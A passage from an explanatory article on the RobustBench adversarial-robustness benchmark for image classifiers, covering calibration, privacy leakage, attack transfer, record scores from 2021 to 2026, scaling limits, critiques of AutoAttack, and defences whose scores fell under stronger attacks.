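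A classifier trained on ten classes should be less confident when it sees something else, such as a house number or a patch of fabric. The team tested this by giving the models images from three other collections and measuring how well confidence separated them from CIFAR-10 images. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The ℓ∞ models did worse than the ordinary model, and extra data did not help them, although it does help ordinary models. The ℓ2 models did about as well as the ordinary one. A model by Augustin and colleagues did better, but they had trained it specifically for this task.

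**Calibration.** A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. To measure this, the team sorted predictions into 15 groups by confidence and took the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group. The *expected calibration error* is the average of these differences, weighted by the size of the groups:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

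Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b and n is the total. The error was about 4% for the ordinary model, while for the ℓ∞ models it averaged 21% and went as high as 70%. Croce and colleagues traced most of this to underconfidence, meaning that the models' accuracy was far higher than their reported confidence. Ordinary networks are usually overconfident. The few overconfident robust models came from methods designed to push the boundary between classes as far from the inputs as possible, instead of training against changes of a fixed size.

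Much of this error is easy to correct by dividing all of a model's scores by a constant, the *temperature*. This changes the model's confidence without changing any prediction, and a temperature below 1 makes an underconfident model more confident. The team searched for the best temperature for each model, which reduced the ordinary model's error from 3.71% to 1.11%. Most robust models still had errors above 1.11% after the same correction, but one ℓ2 model reached 1.00%.

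**Differences between classes.** Average robust accuracy can hide large differences between classes, such as cars and cats. The team measured these differences with the relative standard deviation, which is the standard deviation of robust accuracy over the ten classes divided by its average. To save time, it used a shorter attack whose results were on average within half a point of the full test. Models with higher robust accuracy had a lower relative standard deviation, which the team interpreted as a smaller disparity between classes. Part of this drop comes from dividing by a higher average. If the standard deviation stays at 15 points while the average rises from 45% to 60%, the relative standard deviation drops from 33% to 25%, although the classes are as far apart as before.

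The team studied privacy using *membership inference* attacks, which try to determine whether a particular image was in a model's training set. Models tend to be more confident about images they have trained on, so the attacker can guess "yes" whenever confidence in the correct class is above some threshold. Earlier research had suggested that adversarial training makes these attacks easier. The team found that some robust models leaked more about their training data than ordinary ones, but others did not. The guesses were more accurate when the attacker used adversarial versions of the images.

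The leakage closely followed the *generalization gap*, the difference between accuracy on training images and on test images. A simple attacker ignores confidence and guesses "yes" whenever the model classifies the image correctly. If half of the images come from the training set, this attacker is right with probability

½ + ½ × (training accuracy − test accuracy)

A model that withstands attacks on 90% of its training images but only 60% of its test images would let this attacker guess correctly 65% of the time. With adversarial images, knowing the model's confidence added little to this baseline. This suggests that overfitting is the main source of the leak, so methods that overfit less should also leak less, though the team did not test this in a controlled experiment.

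**Smoothness.** A robust model's scores should not change much when the image changes slightly. For each of 256 images, the team searched for two nearby versions, x₁ and x₂, that made the following ratio as large as possible, and then averaged the results:

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖₁ / ‖x₁ − x₂‖∞

The ratio divides the sum of the changes in all the model's scores by the largest change to any pixel value between two versions of an image, both of which had to lie within 8/255 of the original. A low ratio means a smooth model. Among networks of the same design, the ordinary model was the least smooth at every layer. Across a larger set of models, those with smoother outputs tended to have higher robust accuracy.

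But the ratio depends on the scale of the numbers inside the network, so dividing all the scores by ten makes it ten times smaller without changing any predictions. Two of the most robust models were the smoothest at the output but among the least smooth in their middle layers, possibly because they used a different activation function, the formula a network applies to each unit's output. When the team rescaled every layer's output to the same length, the differences between the robust models shrank to less than a factor of ten.

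**Transfer of attacks.** An attacker without access to a model can build adversarial examples on another model and hope they also fool the target. The team tested this on all pairs of models with one-step and ten-step attacks. Examples built on one robust model worked about equally well against any other robust model, and those built on ordinary models were only slightly less effective against robust targets. Ordinary models were very vulnerable to examples from one another. Transfer was weakest from robust models to ordinary ones, although ordinary models are the easiest to fool directly. Both attacks were much weaker than AutoAttack, and stronger attacks might transfer differently.

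## How the design has held up, 2021 to 2026

### From 59.53% to 73.71%

The model that led the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ ranking at launch had dropped to 36th place by April 2026. The table shows the main steps in between. A WideResNet's name gives its number of layers and then its width, so a WideResNet-70-16 is both deeper and wider than a WideResNet-28-10.

| Date of work | Model | Network | Added training images | Robust accuracy |
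|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | Unlabelled photographs | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | Extra data | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | Extra data | 66.56% |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | Modified WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 71.07% |
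| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 73.71% |

In early 2022, Croce and colleagues still listed the 66.56% model first. Scores next jumped when researchers trained models on CIFAR-10-style pictures from image generators, which could supply almost unlimited training data. The 2024 model was still first in April 2026.

Networks and training sets grew together, but some RobustBench entries help separate their effects. Gowal and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 scored 57.14% without extra data, almost nine points less than the version trained with extra data. They later trained three networks on 100 million generated images each. The smallest scored 58.50%, a WideResNet-28-10 scored 63.38% and a WideResNet-70-16 scored 66.10%. By 2024, a WideResNet-28-10, the same design as the leader at launch, had reached 67.73% with 20 million generated images. More than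 half of the gain since launch was therefore possible without a larger network.

Progress was slower on CIFAR-100, where the best score rose from 36.88% for a model from October 2020 to 42.66% for one from 2023. On ImageNet, the best model from 2020 scores 38.14%. By August 2025, the leader was a different type of network, a large vision transformer, with 59.68%.

### A possible ceiling near 90%

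How much further could larger networks and more data take the CIFAR-10 score? Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They then fitted formulas that predict a model's error, including this one:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

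L measures error on both unaltered and attacked images, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the error that remains however large both become. B and E depend on the quality of the generated images, and better images lower the predicted error.

The fit implied that network size (N) and the amount of training data (D) should grow at nearly the same rate, and that Wang and colleagues had used too large a network for their data. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network of 79 million parameters with the same computing budget as Wang's. It scored 71.59%, while Wang's network, which had 267 million parameters, scored 70.69%. Bartoldson and colleagues used a larger budget for their record model.

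The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited generated images of perfect quality. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. The record model needed a little over 10²¹ operations. The formula was fitted to small models and may not hold at a much larger scale, so the 90% figure is much less certain than the advice on network size.

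To test whether the ceiling was real, three members of the team classified the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had beaten their best model. They got about 64% right. Assuming that people would classify the other 7,371 correctly, the team estimated human accuracy at 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4 got 44% right on the same 2,629 images.

The team judged 727 of the images *invalid*, meaning they no longer clearly showed their labelled class after being altered. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four participants (including GPT-4) labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, as with an altered horse that no longer looked like a horse to them.

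This undermines the benchmark's assumption that a change of 8/255 is too small to alter an image's correct label. Without the 727 images, the record model's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. But only three researchers judged the images, and they had a stake in the result because the experiment was their own. The attack also targeted the network, not the people, so 90.46% does not measure human robust accuracy, and its match with the predicted ceiling may be partly luck. An attack on another model would spoil different images, so deleting these 727 from the test set would not fix the problem for every entry.

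### Is AutoAttack too easy to detect?

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021, revised February 2024), Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues had already criticized the size of the changes. They argued that a limit of 8/255 is unrealistically large because a simple detector can spot the altered images. They also argued that results on small images do not carry over to larger ones.

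Their detector uses a Fourier transform to break an image down into coarse and fine patterns and measure the strength of each. A standard classifier then learns to separate altered images from unaltered ones. One version uses only the image, and another also uses the values inside the attacked network. Lorenz and colleagues multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of altered images that the detector missed. The table gives the results for the image-only detector with a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

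| Dataset and image width | AutoAttack | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 pixels | 0.00% | 0.00% | 53.33% | 42.67% |
| ImageNet, 32 pixels | 11.00% | 11.67% | 53.00% | 48.33% |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels | 4.33% | 4.33% | 48.33% | 46.00% |
| ImageNet, 128 pixels | 0.67% | 2.67% | 51.67% | 41.33% |

AutoAttack's changes were easy to detect, and even easier in larger images. The pattern was the same in photographs of celebrities' faces, where the AutoAttack figure fell from 21.67% at 32 pixels to zero at 128. Lowering the perturbation limit did not make AutoAttack competitive with the attacks that were harder to detect.

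But PGD was about as easy to detect, so the weakness is not specific to AutoAttack. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner look for the smallest change that fools the model, whereas AutoAttack and PGD can use the whole allowance. This difference matters because Lorenz and colleagues attacked ordinary networks, which a tiny change can fool. Every attack has to make larger changes to fool a robust model, and they did not test whether DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner would still escape detection in that case.

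The measure also leaves out false alarms. If the CIFAR-10 test used equal numbers of altered and unaltered images, the reported scores imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 8% of the unaltered ones. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector, although RobustBench assumes an attacker who knows the whole defence. Tramèr and colleagues had already weakened one detector-based defence by using a better attack objective.

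RobustBench tests whether any allowed change fools a classifier, and such a change counts whether or not a separate program could detect it. The experiments therefore do not show that the leaderboard measures robustness wrongly. The broader warning, that a CIFAR-10 score is weak evidence of security in practice, is sound. The RobustBench team accepted much of it in 2021, when it wrote that a high rank does not make a model safe to deploy. In their FAQ, Croce and colleagues defend ℓp robustness partly on other grounds, such as its uses in transfer learning and in making models easier to interpret.

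Those statements do not address Lorenz and colleagues' concern that too strong a benchmark could hold back methods useful in practice, because a disclaimer about deployment does not change what researchers optimise for. The invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found are better evidence that 8/255 is too large, because they concern what people see and come from an attack on a robust model. The ImageNet ranking partly addresses the point about resolution, since it uses larger images at half the limit.

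### Scores that later fell

AutoAttack has remained hard to improve on for models built on ordinary adversarial training. RobustBench credits a 2024 attack called MALT with lowering two scores on the CIFAR-100 ranking, by 0.01 and 0.06 percentage points. Adding the MultiTargeted attack lowered CIFAR-10 scores by at most 0.13 points.

Entries that added an unusual component to such a model fared worse. The last column gives the score of the model each entry started from.

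| Entry | Dataset | AutoAttack | Best known | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Neural ODE | CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, modified WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |

In all four cases, the modified model scored higher than the original under AutoAttack but lower under a better attack. Stable Neural ODE adds a block that processes the image's features by solving a differential equation. Its score fell by seven points when it was tested on adversarial examples built against the original model. Reusing examples this way is one of the simplest checks for obfuscated gradients, since it needs no gradient from the added block.

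MeanSparse, by Amini and colleagues, inserts an operation that removes small variations in a network's internal values. Where it does this, a small change in the input doesn't affect the output, so gradients carry little information. The better attack combined Auto-PGD with a remedy for this problem, the smooth approximation that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had described in 2018.

The automatic warning flagged Stable Neural ODE but none of the MeanSparse models in the table, evidently because Square Attack broke too few extra images to trigger it. The *best known robust accuracy* column worked as intended, because RobustBench ranks models by it. Without the extra evaluation, a MeanSparse model would rank first on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

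Later work has tended to support the restrictions on entries. *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* is a defence with random preprocessing, so RobustBench would not accept it. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that two existing tests would have shown that its original evaluation was untrustworthy. One test plots the model's error around an image, and the plot for this defence was full of spikes, which trap an attack that follows the gradient. Fixing the random choices made the plot much smoother, although a significant trap remained.

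The ban on optimization loops at prediction time has been tested less. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) reports obfuscated gradients in two earlier defences, CAAA and SODEF (the Stable Neural ODE method), because black-box attacks were more effective against them than AutoAttack. The paper also proposes its own test-time defence and reports that it held up when AutoAttack used twice as many steps and up to ten restarts. This result is encouraging but does not justify dropping the restriction, because AutoAttack with more steps and restarts is still not an attack designed for the defence, and the paper's other checks resemble the list of warning signs that Popovic and colleagues had criticised.

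### The cost in ordinary accuracy

RobustBench shows each model's standard accuracy but gives little sense of how good that figure is. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary models. The points of comparison were the best and median published scores on each dataset, the best score as of each robust model's publication year, and the score of an ordinary network with the same or a similar architecture. The table gives the average results in percentage points.

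| Ranking | Robust models | Mean standard accuracy | Below the best ordinary model | Below a matched network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 |

The last column is the best guide to how much robust training lowers standard accuracy, since the best ordinary models also use newer architectures and sometimes far more data. But 94 of the 184 matches are approximate. For example, Bunzel had no published score for an ordinary WideResNet-70-16 and used a WideResNet-40-8 instead. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks from 17.47 to 13.96 points, while the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ gap grows slightly, to 7.92. Some robust models also had extra training data that their ordinary counterparts lacked, which would make the loss in accuracy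 look smaller than it is.

The loss of standard accuracy is smaller at the top of the ranking. The ten CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models with the highest AutoAttack scores were on average 5.85 points below the best ordinary model. An ensemble by Bai and colleagues that mixes robust and ordinary networks reached 95.23% standard accuracy and 68.06% robust accuracy. Its standard accuracy was higher than that of the ordinary model RobustBench has listed since launch (94.78%), but more than four points below that of the best ordinary model.

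RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and ImageNet lists each include one ordinary model, so Bunzel's claim that it provides no ordinary baselines is slightly too strong. It would be fairer to say that a single WideResNet-28-10 is a poor reference for 98 models of different sizes and designs.

*VanillaBench* also shows how easily readers can miss the corrected scores. Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack accuracy, which puts a MeanSparse model first in all four rankings. Bunzel gives the ImageNet model 62.12%, but the corrected score listed by Croce and colleagues is 58.92%, lower than the 59.56% of the model it was based on.

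### Extensions and upkeep

In May 2022, the team made its main extension after the conference paper by adding 3D Common Corruptions to the ImageNet corruption ranking. These 12 types of image damage take the geometry of a scene into account, so that fog, for instance, can thicken with distance. They are more realistic than the original 15 and can help test whether a model has merely adapted to the older set. Models are still ranked by their scores on the older set. That month the team also corrected an error in how it resized the corrupted ImageNet pictures, and the top two models changed places.

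In August 2025 the software still supported only ℓ∞ changes, ℓ2 changes and corruptions, on the same three image collections as in 2021. The team had planned to add sparse changes (which alter only a few pixels), several limits at once, and tasks other than image classification. Several of its members worked on JailbreakBench (2024), a benchmark for attacks that make language models produce harmful content.

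A sparse ranking would need a different set of attacks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026), which uses RobustBench's CIFAR-10 models, compares several sparse attacks. Two established attacks left 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images unbroken as the strongest existing combination of attacks, so a poor choice of test could still badly overstate robustness.

Maintenance has slowed. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, recorded the last code change on 31 March 2025 and a new package release on 11 April, and it had recorded nothing further by the end of August. The top two entries in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 corruption ranking, tied at 92.78%, date from 2021 and 2022. In July 2026, Bunzel found no model on the site newer than 2024. The models remain in use, and the software package was downloaded about 2,000 times a month in 2025.
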